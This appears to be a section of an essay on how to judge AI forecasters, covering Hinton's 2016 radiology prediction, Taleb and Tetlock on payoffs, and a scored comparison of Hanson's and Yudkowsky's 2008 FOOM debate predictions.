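Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky was early, but doubts how much this shows. In his later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he compared Yudkowsky with the first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. That person noticed something others were dismissing, but isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether the theory is true. Pioneers may be attached to their ideas. They may also have "front-ran the evidence", since being too confident is one way to be early.

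A simple model shows why we can't judge forecasters only by how early they made their predictions. Three people follow the evidence about a new technology, and each year's evidence multiplies their odds that it will be important. One of them is more perceptive and notices twice as much in the evidence as the others do.

| Reader | Belief at the start | Odds multiply each year by | First year above 50% |
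|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1% | 2 | 7th |
| Perceptive | 1% | 4 | 4th |
| Credulous | 10% | 2 | 4th |

The perceptive and credulous readers reach the same view in the same year, three years before the careful one. We can tell the first two apart only by reading their reasons or by looking at what they said about technologies that came to nothing. The perceptive reader would also have noticed more of the evidence against those technologies, while the credulous one would have started each time with a belief ten times too high. This is why Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology matters when judging his forecasts about AI.

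Garfinkel also imagined someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and most people raised their estimates, though not to anywhere near 50%. That shift doesn't show that 50% was reasonable in 2020. Similarly, many people have moved towards Yudkowsky's view of AI, but this doesn't show that he was well calibrated. Garfinkel would give some extra credit to those who moved, because changing your mind is evidence of open-mindedness. His example is Karnofsky, who once publicly dismissed the risks of AI and later wrote an analysis of why he had done so.

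The second complaint is that a broad claim of importance is very hard to get wrong. If a technology has a 1% chance each year of becoming enormously important, someone who guesses that this will happen within ten years has about a 10% chance of being right. Someone who guessed in 2008 that it would happen "this century" has about a 60% chance, so a correct guess deserves much less credit. One reviewer of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* distinguished forecasting from writing things that readers will later interpret as correct predictions. The reviewer called the second "the skill of astrologers" and suspected it whenever people still disagree about a prediction after its time has passed.

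#### What each side says in reply

Admirers answer that the early forecasters did risk something. They gave up other careers, and Yudkowsky founded an institute. Bensinger argued that a teenager who holds an equally strange belief and does nothing about it deserves less respect than Yudkowsky does. This is a fair point about character, and Yudkowsky's commitment shows that he meant what he said. But people also devote their lives to perpetual motion machines, so his commitment is weak evidence that he was right.

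Garfinkel used a thought experiment to try to separate a thinker's influence from his reliability. He imagined that Yudkowsky had written the same things but never published them, and that a freak magnetic storm had put the ideas into his readers' heads instead. The storm would then have caused the effect on the world, but Yudkowsky's beliefs would be just as good, so Garfinkel saw no reason to trust him any less.

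Another commenter replied that publishing the ideas was evidence that Yudkowsky thought them important enough to spread, and that we couldn't give him credit for that judgment if he had left them in a drawer. The commenter added that many intelligent people had examined his ideas and agreed, and that the storm wouldn't be evidence of that.

The reply is right that choosing a subject to work on can be a kind of prediction. But a grader then has to count all of Yudkowsky's choices, including the years he spent on designing an AI by hand and on the programming language Flare. Agreement among his readers also counts for less if they learned the subject from him, because their judgments aren't independent.

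These arguments support giving forecasters a good deal of credit for saying that AI was worth studying when few people thought so. They support giving much less credit for confidence that AI would succeed, unless the forecaster gave reasons that a careful reader of the time would have found convincing.

### Why payoffs matter as well as hit rates

A person who acts on a forecast cares about how much she stands to gain or lose, as well as whether the forecast is right. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) retells a story from his first book for general readers. A trader tells his boss that he expects the market to rise. The boss is furious when he discovers that the trader has bet on a fall.

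The trader hasn't contradicted himself. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, a rise is more likely, but the average change is a fall of 2.3% (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10). Someone who always bets on a fall will lose on seven days out of ten, on average, but make money over time.

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguish predictions with only two outcomes, such as whether a candidate wins, from exposure to outcomes that can come in any size, such as the damage from a war or the sales of a new product. Most things that matter to people are of the second kind, and yes-or-no predictions capture them poorly.

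The gap depends on how extreme the large outcomes can be. Consider floods deeper than some mark K, and assume that damage rises in proportion to depth. The expected damage is the chance of passing K times the average depth of the floods that do. A person who thinks only about whether the water will pass K may in effect treat every such flood as exactly K deep. With a bell curve this does little harm for a very high mark, since floods that pass it barely do so. But some quantities have "fat tails", which means that the chance of exceeding K shrinks only in proportion to K^−α, where α is a fixed number above 1. For a high mark, the true expected damage is then larger than the simple figure by a factor of

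α / (α − 1)

The factor is 1.5 if α is 3, and nearly 8 if α is 1.15, a value Taleb uses in one of his illustrations.

Taleb thinks almost all economic quantities, including company sizes, have tails of this kind or close to it. Nobody has measured α for the importance of new technologies. But if it is low, two people who both answered "yes" to "Will AI be important?" may have expected effects of very different sizes, and knowing that both were right does little to help a government decide how much to prepare.

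Taleb and Tetlock later disagreed about tournaments in which people forecast hundreds of yes-or-no events. Tetlock and his colleagues defended them. Over four years and more than 400 questions, their forecasters' average Brier scores (lower is better) were 25% to 70% lower than those of several rivals, including a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to secret information. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) replied that expert judgment fails to reflect the risk of extreme events, and that tournaments don't fit the methods used to assess that risk. The two positions conflict less than their tone suggests, because an expected payoff depends on both the probability of an event and its size, and tournaments test how well people judge probability.

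#### An example with research money

A donor in 2005 can pay for early research on AI safety. It costs 5, and it returns 100 if AI proves important and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance that AI proves important, her expected gain is

100p − 5

which is positive whenever p is above 5%. She should fund the research if she believes a forecaster who says 30%, and also if she believes one who says 60%. She shouldn't if she believes one who says 1%. For this decision, the difference between 30% and 60% doesn't matter, and the difference between 1% and 30% matters a great deal. Somebody who persuaded donors in 2005 to stop treating AI as a 1% possibility did something useful even if his own figure was far too high.

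The example also limits what we can infer from people's decisions to stake their careers on AI. Someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of mattering might sensibly have made the same choice as someone who thought it had a 90% chance. The choice shows that they took the idea seriously, as Matthews says, but not that they were good at estimating the odds.

The details matter again when the donor chooses which research to fund. Suppose one project will help only if programmers write advanced AI by hand, and another will help only if companies train it on huge amounts of data. Each costs 5 and returns 100 if AI proves important and is built the way the project assumes. The table shows the expected gains according to two advisers.

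| Adviser | Chance AI proves important | If so, chance that it is trained | Gain from research on hand-written AI | Gain from research on trained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 60% | 10% | 49 | 1 |
| Karl | 30% | 80% | 1 | 19 |

AI proved important, and companies trained it. Ines was closer on importance, but a donor with money for only one project would have lost 5 by following her advice and gained 95 by following Karl's. By either adviser's figures, a donor who could afford both projects should have funded both, since even the less promising one was worth slightly more than it cost. Mistaken details therefore do less damage to people who can divide their resources among several options than to a student who has to choose one career.

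Dates can matter in the same way. If the donor could instead invest her 5 at 5% a year, she would have about 13 after twenty years. Research that pays off only after twenty years is then worth funding now if p is above 13%, rather than 5%.

Ngo similarly played down exact probabilities, arguing that someone who gives nanotechnology a 50% chance within a decade and someone who gives it 90% will probably both recommend working on it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the figures matter greatly to anyone choosing between causes. Work to prevent a deadly pandemic, for example, has lasting value only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. It keeps 95% of that value if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, but only 1% if the chance is 99%.

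High payoffs can excuse a low hit rate only if the forecaster admitted beforehand that it would be low. If an investor predicts that one in twenty of her companies will succeed, nineteen failures don't count against her forecast, but they do if she promised that every company would succeed, even if she made just as much money. Early spending on AI safety may likewise have been a good bet, but that doesn't vindicate anyone who called the outcome nearly certain. Appeals to high payoffs are also easy to abuse, because a person who imagines a large enough payoff can justify acting on any probability, however small. Donors should therefore ask for independent evidence of both the payoff and the probability.

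### Which details carry the conclusion

A reader can tell a supporting detail from an incidental one by writing down the forecaster's conclusion or advice, assuming the detail is false, and checking whether the conclusion still follows from the rest of the argument. If it does, the detail was incidental.

It helps to include details that the forecaster never stated but had to assume, and it is important to judge the claim by the argument the forecaster gave at the time. A defender can nearly always find a new argument for an old conclusion. The new argument may be sound, but the credit for it belongs to whoever found it.

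#### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, made the forecast that best shows the need for this test. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said it was "completely obvious" that within five years, or ten at most, AI would do radiologists' work better than they could. He advised people to stop training radiologists at once.

| Detail | Does the advice survive if the detail is false? | Kind of detail | What happened |
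|---|---|---|---|
| The AI will use deep learning | Yes, any equally good AI would do | Incidental | Right so far |
| AI will beat people at reading scans within five to ten years | No | Supporting | Hinton now says his timing was wrong |
| Reading scans is nearly all of the job (unstated) | No | Supporting | Wrong |
| Demand won't grow enough to keep doctors busy (unstated) | No | Supporting | Wrong |
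| Insurers will pay for a reading with no doctor involved (unstated) | No | Supporting | Mostly wrong in America |

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist interviewed for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). As of May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose by 9% in 2025, to $571,000. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that federal statisticians forecast 5% growth in radiology employment between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

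Rising pay and unfilled jobs are better evidence against Hinton than the number of radiologists, because they show that employers want more of them. Training a radiologist in the United States takes at least nine years from the start of medical school, so many of those now working had started before Hinton made his prediction. Their number would have held up for a while even if employers had stopped wanting them.

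Quiroz-Gutierrez gives several reasons. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures, so they can spend the time that AI saves on other work. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Radiologists' caseloads also rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI has made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Hinton was right that AI would matter in radiology, but it also created more work for radiologists.

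In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together.

This defense rescues the forecast but undermines the advice, because if AI only helps with images, there was no reason to stop training doctors who also do much other work. The advice also depended on the timing. A student who entered medical school in 2016 could have qualified in about 2025 and then worked for thirty years or more, so even a delay of ten or fifteen years would have made the training worthwhile.

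In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans writes that he found Hinton's prediction compelling but didn't think the prescription was obvious. Gans and his colleagues had studied what radiologists do. A grader could have separated the prediction from the prescription in 2016, without waiting ten years for the figures.

Hinton's advice looks worse when we weigh the harm from each possible mistake. Suppose that training a radiologist nobody needs does 1 unit of harm, and that lacking one whom patients need does 3. A country should then stop training only if the chance that it won't need the radiologist is above 75%. Early safety research was worth funding at a probability of 6%, so exaggeration did donors little harm, but Hinton's advice made sense only if he was both confident and right. The Decoder judged that the results for patients could have been severe if the profession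 had followed it. A writer in The New Republic who works in the field knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions, and described months-long imaging backlogs at some centers.

#### One detail, two pieces of advice

A detail may support one piece of advice and be incidental to another. Garfinkel pointed out that early presentations of AI risk often began by arguing for a fast takeoff and built everything else on that. Suppose a reader in 2010 gave a fast takeoff an 80% chance, and put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if takeoff was fast and 10% if it was slow. Her overall estimate would have been 42% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1).

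If she then learns that takeoff will be slow, her estimate falls to 10%. Research that is worth funding at any estimate above 5% is still worth funding, so the speed was incidental to that decision. But if she would leave her job to work on AI only when the danger was above 30%, the speed was a supporting detail, and she should now keep her job. Garfinkel allowed that someone might build a very strong case for AI risk without a fast takeoff. He objected that the early authors hadn't done so, and therefore weren't entitled to their confidence.

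### Better prediction or better attention

In 2025, after *AI 2027* came out, a reader went back to Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* and was struck by how much it had got right. The reader asked Kokotajlo whether he had been unusually good at predicting, or had paid attention to the right subject when few people were looking and then made fairly basic extrapolations.

Kokotajlo answered that the second is the best way of doing the first. He also recalled people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him in 2021 that the scenario seemed about right. This suggests that much of what now looks prophetic was ordinary opinion within a small, well-informed group. We can't be sure, because he was recalling friendly remarks four years later and those people hadn't written their own forecasts.

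Recognizing what deserves attention is a real skill. Someone had to decide in 2021 that language models deserved a year-by-year forecast, just as Yudkowsky and Hanson had to decide in 2008 that AI deserved weeks of argument. When we judge the claim that AI was worth studying, these forecasters deserve most of their credit for choosing the subject.

A forecaster's advantage from paying attention to a subject early fades sooner than an advantage from better judgment. Suppose an attentive forecaster has a Brier score of 0.15 and everyone else, having given the subject no thought, scores 0.25. Her skill score against them is 40%. A few years later the subject is in the news every day and everyone else has improved to 0.16. She is as accurate as before, but her skill score has fallen to 6%. If her advantage had come from better judgment about the same facts, more of it would have survived.

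A forecaster is best compared with people who were paying the same attention at the same time. For Kokotajlo in 2021, those people were employees of AI companies rather than the public, and few of them recorded their forecasts. The evidence from 2025 is mixed. *AI 2027* forecast AI companies' revenue better than the AI Digest's panel of enthusiasts did, but both were too optimistic about how well AI would do on a test of fixing software faults. One reader thought most of *AI 2027* was already the standard view in well-informed circles. Kokotajlo attributed about two-thirds of that impression to how much the reader had learned since 2021, and the rest to *AI 2027* being somewhat more cautious.

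Paying close attention to AI may also help less in forecasting what comes next. Kokotajlo described *AI 2027* as more speculative than his earlier scenario because, after about two years of ordinary growth, it tries to forecast what happens when AI takes over AI research. An attentive person in 2021 could extend trends that others hadn't noticed, but there is no trend to extend for AI research run by AI because nobody has seen it yet.

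## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, scored

Hanson and Yudkowsky both deserve credit for taking AI seriously in 2008, so their debate is a good test of how to judge forecasters on the details. They answered the same questions at the same time, and each knew what the other expected, so a grader can compare them with each other instead of finding an outside comparator.

Most of the record is also in one place. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the two men's blog posts from late 2008, the transcript of a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and several later pieces. In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn compared their predictions in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, using only this book, partly to avoid cherry-picking. Both men kept arguing after the book came out, and a LessWrong reference page with the same title as the book lists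 further posts from 2014 and 2017. Those posts help explain what each man thinks he meant, but they shouldn't count as predictions about anything that had already happened when they were written.

During the debate, Hanson said of a list of Kurzweil's old forecasts that a scorer wants a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same items. He and Yudkowsky often made forecasts about the same questions but rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for their debate.

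### What each man claimed

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2013) summarized the two positions when the book appeared. Hanson expected people to learn to copy human brains into software (brain emulation) and cheap copies of skilled workers to then transform the economy. Yudkowsky gave more weight to the possibility that an AI would design a smarter AI, which would design a smarter one still, until, within weeks or even hours, one of them could take over the world.

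Yudkowsky called this sudden jump a "foom" and thought it was likely. He pictured a small team finding some deep new insights and writing, in its basement, an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. He allowed for a slower foom than people tend to remember, writing in December 2008 that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years.

Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's mental work, and that the economy might then grow much faster. But he doubted that one project could outgrow everyone else. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this large head start, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over anything. Hanson concluded that useful tools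 need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky's example was the human brain. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people but do no science, so he thought a small change in design must have made an enormous difference. Hanson thought people had pulled ahead because language let them pass on what they learned.

This disagreement about the past led to different expectations about what AI would need. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more insights would be enough, and he ruled out a thousand. Hanson replied that a mind is like New York, which works mainly because it has so much in it, and that few New Yorkers would move to a better-planned city in the desert.

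Yudkowsky also thought computing power wasn't the main obstacle. He told the audience he wasn't very afraid of governments building AI, because it would take bright researchers who weren't constantly asked for progress reports, not just "warm computers". In a passage that 1a3orn quotes, he roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Hanson said less about hardware, but he later wrote that AI succeeds when computers become cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.

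They also disagreed about whether AI projects would share their improvements. Yudkowsky compared the projects to species, whose members exchange genes only with each other. Hanson compared them to early car makers. Although an inventor can build any car he likes, an industry has to build cars that fit the same roads and filling stations.

Cyc was a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, whose staff typed common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its contents if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed. But he wrote that Cyc gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI soon. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon.

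Each claim in the table is worded so that Yudkowsky supports it and Hanson opposes or doubts it. Details are classed as supporting or incidental on the assumption that Yudkowsky's conclusion is that one AI will suddenly outgrow the world, and Hanson's is that many people and companies will share the growth.

| Claim | Stated confidence | Outcome by late 2026 | Kind of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small team can build the decisive AI | Yudkowsky: "we tend to visualize" it. Hanson: "a small chance" | Large companies lead | Supports funding a small team; incidental to a sudden jump |
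| It won't need great computing power | Yudkowsky: "rough estimate". Hanson: none | Wrong so far | Supporting |
| It needs about ten more insights | Yudkowsky: "probably". Hanson: none | Nobody agrees how to count them | Supporting |
| It needs little of the knowledge people have built up | Yudkowsky: "should". Hanson: "my opinion" | Mostly wrong so far | Supporting |
| One general design can handle many kinds of task | None | Mostly right | Supporting |
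| Improvements stay with the project that makes them | Yudkowsky: "likely". Hanson: none | Techniques spread; what a model has learned mostly doesn't | Supporting |
| Designed AI comes before brain emulation | Both very unsure of dates | Right so far | Incidental |
| Cyc is a dead end | Yudkowsky: "unreservedly hopeless". Hanson: "we just don't know" | Right | Incidental |
| One AI suddenly outgrows the rest of the world | Yudkowsky: "likely". Hanson: "a small chance" | Open | The conclusion itself |

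Hanson's case for shared growth doesn't depend on emulation, though he thought emulation slightly more likely than designed AI to come first. At Jane Street he said it was the route on which he could most easily imagine one team getting far ahead. A copy of a brain doesn't work at all until it is finished, and then it works as well as a person. If computers were cheap when the first team succeeded, it could run a great many copies before anyone else had one. Hanson thought this fairly unlikely. If emulation never arrives, one of the exceptions to shared growth disappears. The failure of Cyc also does his case little harm, because his argument depended on knowledge being important, not on Lenat's way of collecting it.

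Computing power is harder to classify. 1a3orn argues that an AI that needs more machines has to buy, rent or steal them, which takes time and attracts attention. So a need for computing power makes a sudden jump less likely but doesn't rule one out. Yudkowsky allowed that some large agency might build the first such AI on huge amounts of hardware.

### The published verdicts

1a3orn asked of each prediction whose followers the future would have surprised more, which is roughly a log score without numerical probabilities. Yudkowsky won on Cyc and, by a small margin, on emulation. Hanson won on computing power, on whether AI systems could exchange what they had learned, and on whether projects could use each other's improved methods. 1a3orn found the evidence too unclear to pick a winner on the importance of human knowledge or the simplicity of AI designs. Overall, 1a3orn concluded that Hanson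 probably did "a little better", though weighting the predictions differently could make the two level or put Hanson well ahead.

Hanson wins three to two, but two of his wins have the same cause. Nearly the whole industry settled on one design, the transformer, which made it easier to reuse trained models and to copy methods. Counting those two wins as one ties the score at two each.

Garfinkel was much harder on Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky had confidently taken an extreme position and defended it weakly. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists the reasons Garfinkel found in the debate: a person's genes take up less than a gigabyte, the brain doesn't look very complicated next to a computer's operating system, a small difference separates people from chimpanzees, and natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind. These are reasons to think a compact program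 could be intelligent, but they are weak evidence about whether a few programmers could find it or how quickly it would improve once they had. Because this criticism is about Yudkowsky's argument, it would still be fair if a foom happened.

Garfinkel is less fair about how extreme the forecast was. He writes that Yudkowsky thought output might plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week once an AI had nanotechnology. That figure came from Hanson, who was describing what he took Yudkowsky to believe. Yudkowsky replied that it didn't sound right, except perhaps for the very last stage. He pictured some years of work before the AI reached a critical point, then growth of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology. A grader should record Yudkowsky's own forecast, which is still astonishing.

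Christiano thought the basement story had become even less likely since 2008, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars and the important results increasingly come from giant ones. In his view, people now argue about whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion, a different question from whether nine people could take over the world. He also doubted that Yudkowsky had made enough precise predictions to evaluate.

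In the comments on 1a3orn's comparison, however, Christiano gave Yudkowsky the point about sharing, since companies mostly train each new system without reusing the old ones. He gave Hanson the point about human knowledge, because the systems people were excited about relied heavily on imitating human experts. He thought it reasonable to wait before judging most of the other questions.

Habryka was surprised that 1a3orn had given Hanson the point about sharing, because it seemed to him almost impossible for two language models to exchange what they had learned. Another reader answered that researchers had merged related models by averaging their weights, and that hobbyists were improving small models by training them on text from GPT-4. Critics replied that averaging works only for models that shared the start of their training.

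The two sides disagree partly about facts, which people can test by measuring how well a merged model performs, but they are also scoring different claims. Yudkowsky was mostly right that two AIs would store their thoughts in what amounted to different languages. Hanson was also right that the industry would adopt common standards and that improvements would spread. In 2026, models that anyone can download were only about three to six months behind the best ones. Hanson's claim matters more for the argument about takeoff, because a leader's rivals can catch up by copying its methods even if their models can't use its model's internal representations.

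Yudkowsky says he did better than Hanson. His main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go in 2017 without studying any human games and became better than any person. He took this as proof that a good design could surpass centuries of human knowledge. Hanson thought it proved very little, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly. Language models later provided evidence for Hanson's side, since companies train them on a large fraction of everything people have written. 1a3orn treats neither case as decisive. Hanson's position is stronger for now, because language models do far more kinds of work than a Go program.

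Yudkowsky also claims credit for predicting how general these models are. He recalls telling Hanson that people can design cars although no part of the brain evolved for it, and says that GPT-3 generalized even more widely than he had argued. 1a3orn searched the book for the argument about cars and couldn't find it, but did find a related claim, that an AI able to replace a biologist could learn many other jobs. Hanson told the Jane Street audience that a head contains millions of algorithms and that computers were slowly acquiring more of them. Someone who believed that would have been more surprised by a single system that writes poems and fixes software than someone who agreed with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky therefore deserves some credit, but less than he claims, because neither man said clearly that a simple design would be enough.

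Some of 1a3orn's readers defended Yudkowsky on computing power as well. One thought that people in 2008 would have got a long way with the computers of the time if they'd had today's research papers. That may be right, but nobody can test it. Another pointed out that a trained language model can run on a laptop. 1a3orn replied that the small models were much worse than the large ones and couldn't keep learning. A grader has to score what happened, and so far the companies with the best AI have all used vast amounts of computing power.

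Garfinkel, Christiano and Yudkowsky agree about most of what has happened since 2008. Garfinkel and Christiano judge Yudkowsky's record poorly because they give most weight to his expectation that a small team with a modest computer could build powerful AI. Yudkowsky judges it favorably because he cares more about how general AI turned out to be and how quickly it learns.

### Has a takeoff begun?

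The formal motion in the Jane Street debate was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate more of the world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Hanson estimated that farming had spread about half through the first farmers' descendants and half through neighbors who copied them. A grader could use that share as a threshold and say that Yudkowsky wins if one project controls more than half of the world's output within two years of the start of a takeoff. Hanson wins if growth becomes many times faster and no project reaches that threshold. Neither has happened, so the claim remains open.

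Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about much of what would decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Hanson listed conditions that widen or narrow that gap, such as how fast information leaks and how many standards competitors share. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and suggested several more, including "recursivity", or how quickly a project's output helps to improve the project itself.

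The evidence up to 2026 favors Hanson on leaks and standards. The leading American companies were within about two months of each other at the end of 2025. No company has kept a large lead for long, and they all sell their products to the public, which would be hard for a secret project to do.

The evidence on recursivity is mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude writes 90% of the company's code, which suggests that AI already does much of the work of building AI, though lines of code aren't the same as progress. The estimates cited above of how much AI speeds up coding range from METR's 1.04 times to the four times reported by Anthropic's staff.

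Even the higher figure would speed up research by much less than four times. If coding takes up a fraction f of the work and becomes s times as fast, the work as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If coding is half of the work of research, coding four times as fast makes research 1.6 times as fast. With METR's figure, research would be only 2% faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. The limit disappears only if AI can also do the rest of the work, which is the situation Yudkowsky was talking about.

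Yudkowsky used a nuclear reactor to explain why an AI takeoff might come suddenly. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more on average, but keeps growing if each leads to 1.0006. Similarly, suppose each improvement to an AI makes possible another one k times as large. If k is below 1, a first improvement of size 1 leads to a total of 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else runs out. Modest gains today are therefore weak evidence against a takeoff later.

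They aren't much evidence for one either. Passing the threshold doesn't by itself make growth fast. If k is 1.0006, the improvements need more than 1,100 rounds to double in size. Those rounds take almost no time in a reactor, but a round of AI research may involve months of training or building new data centers. Hanson also objected that real feedback loops usually run into diminishing returns, so a foom would need an exceptionally strong one. Nobody has measured k for AI research.

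Speed also affects how much a small lead is worth. If two projects grow at the same rate, double in ability every d months and stand L months apart, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

Hanson said that growth became a hundred or more times faster in earlier transitions. If an economy that now doubles every 35 years sped up a hundredfold, it would double about every four months, and a two-month lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.4. The leader would be richer than its rivals but wouldn't rule them. If ability doubled every week, a two-month lead would make the leader about 400 times as capable. The close race between today's companies therefore fits Hanson's picture at present, but it would offer little protection against a takeoff as fast as the one Yudkowsky described.

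The wider economy shows no sign of either kind of takeoff. American output per hour is growing at about 2% a year, but Hanson's transition would need growth many times faster. He hasn't won this argument yet, because the change he predicted hasn't come either.

### Three ways of weighing the claims

We can compare the two men by giving a point on each claim to whoever was closer, or half a point each if they were equally close. The comparison leaves out takeoff, which is still unresolved, and the number of insights, which nobody knows how to count. It treats team size and computing power as one claim, because the cost of computing is a large part of why small teams fell behind.

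This leaves seven claims. Hanson and Yudkowsky tie on importance, since both expected machine intelligence to change the world, and Hanson told Yudkowsky that somebody ought to be working on his scenario. Hanson wins on resources and human knowledge. Yudkowsky wins on general designs, emulation and Cyc. Published verdicts disagree on the seventh claim, sharing, so the table shows Hanson's share of the points under each way of scoring it. "Supporting details only" counts resources, human knowledge, general designs and sharing. "Importance dominant" gives importance 70% of the weight and each of the other claims 5%.

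| Who wins on sharing | All claims equal | Supporting details only | Importance dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Half each | 43% | 63% | 48% |
| Yudkowsky | 36% | 50% | 45% |

The middle row is the fairest, because each man was right about the kind of sharing he had in mind. In that row, Yudkowsky is slightly ahead when all claims count equally, Hanson is clearly ahead on supporting details, and the two are almost level when importance dominates. Yudkowsky's slight lead is fragile, because the men would be level if we scored team size and computing power separately.

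The scores in the third column depend almost entirely on what "importance" means. If it means that designed AI deserved early attention, a grader might give Yudkowsky the whole point, and Hanson's share in the middle row would fall to 13%. If it means that AI would become a large industry before it did anything more dramatic, Hanson might get the whole point, and his share would rise to 83%. People who say one of them "was right about the big thing" have usually chosen one of these meanings without saying so.

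No ranking of the two men holds under all three weightings. Hanson does best when we count only the details that supported each man's argument, however we score the dispute over sharing, because his clearest mistakes were about Cyc and emulation, which his argument didn't need. Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about resources, and it damaged his account of how a takeoff would start. Whatever the weights, neither man's record is enough better than the other's to settle their disagreement about takeoff.

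### A verdict on each man

Hanson understood how AI would develop as an industry better than Yudkowsky did. He expected common standards, improvements that spread between rivals, and heavy reliance on hardware and existing human knowledge. He was too hopeful about Cyc, brain emulation has not arrived, and he seems to have underrated how much one general design could do. These mistakes would have mattered to someone who invested in emulation on his advice, but they barely weaken his argument that many companies would share the gains. He gave too few probabilities for us to judge his calibration. His central forecast, of much faster growth that no single project controls, is still untested.

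Yudkowsky was right that designed AI would come before emulation, that Cyc was hopeless, and that a single system could learn many kinds of work. He was wrong, so far, about who would build the most capable AI and what they would need. Those errors count heavily against his plan for a small team, but less against his warning about a sudden jump, which a large company's AI could still make. His arguments for the jump were too weak to justify the confidence he expressed, though critics have sometimes described the forecast as more extreme than it was. The debate shows that he was good at seeing which approaches to AI would fail and poor at judging the resources success would require, but it leaves open whether he is right about takeoff.

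## How far a good record carries over to the next claim

Hanson and Yudkowsky did well on some kinds of prediction and badly on others, so how much their records should count in a new dispute depends on how closely that dispute resembles the questions already settled. If a mechanic can tell from the noise which part of your engine is failing, you'd trust her about the fault, but you might want a second opinion on how long the car will last or whether it is worth repairing.

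A forecaster can be right about AI's importance and wrong about its dangers. Both predictions depend on what machines will be able to do, but the dangers also depend on what the machines will aim for, whether their makers can correct them and how governments will react. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expected AI to transform the world, but Kurzweil looked forward to merging with it and Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone. AI's success as an industry is not evidence for one of these outcomes over the other.

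Accuracy about next year doesn't guarantee accuracy about the next fifty years. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, but those records cover short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Nobody has measured a similar advantage for events decades away.

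A forecaster who describes a problem correctly may also recommend the wrong response, because a recommendation depends on a claim about what would happen if somebody acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI programs now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI programs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. People may not have the same weakness, but Hinton's advice about radiologists failed on a similar kind of question.

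If skill at each kind of question follows a bell curve, we can estimate how much of an advantage should carry over:

expected standing on the new question = r × standing on the old one

Someone who forecasts next year's test scores better than 98% of her colleagues is about two standard deviations above average. How well we should expect her to forecast catastrophes depends on r, the correlation between the two skills. We should expect her to do better than about 95% of her colleagues if r is 0.8, but only about 66% if r is 0.2. Nobody knows r for AI catastrophes, because nobody can score those forecasts yet.

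### The argument over deference

Garfinkel, Ngo and Shah debated in 2022 what a reader should do in this position. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that the exact estimate matters because people who overestimate the danger may neglect other threats, live in needless fear and seem cultish to those they hope to recruit. He worried most about newcomers, who may not know how widely opinions vary. He therefore accepted Yudkowsky's originality but gave his probabilities no special weight.

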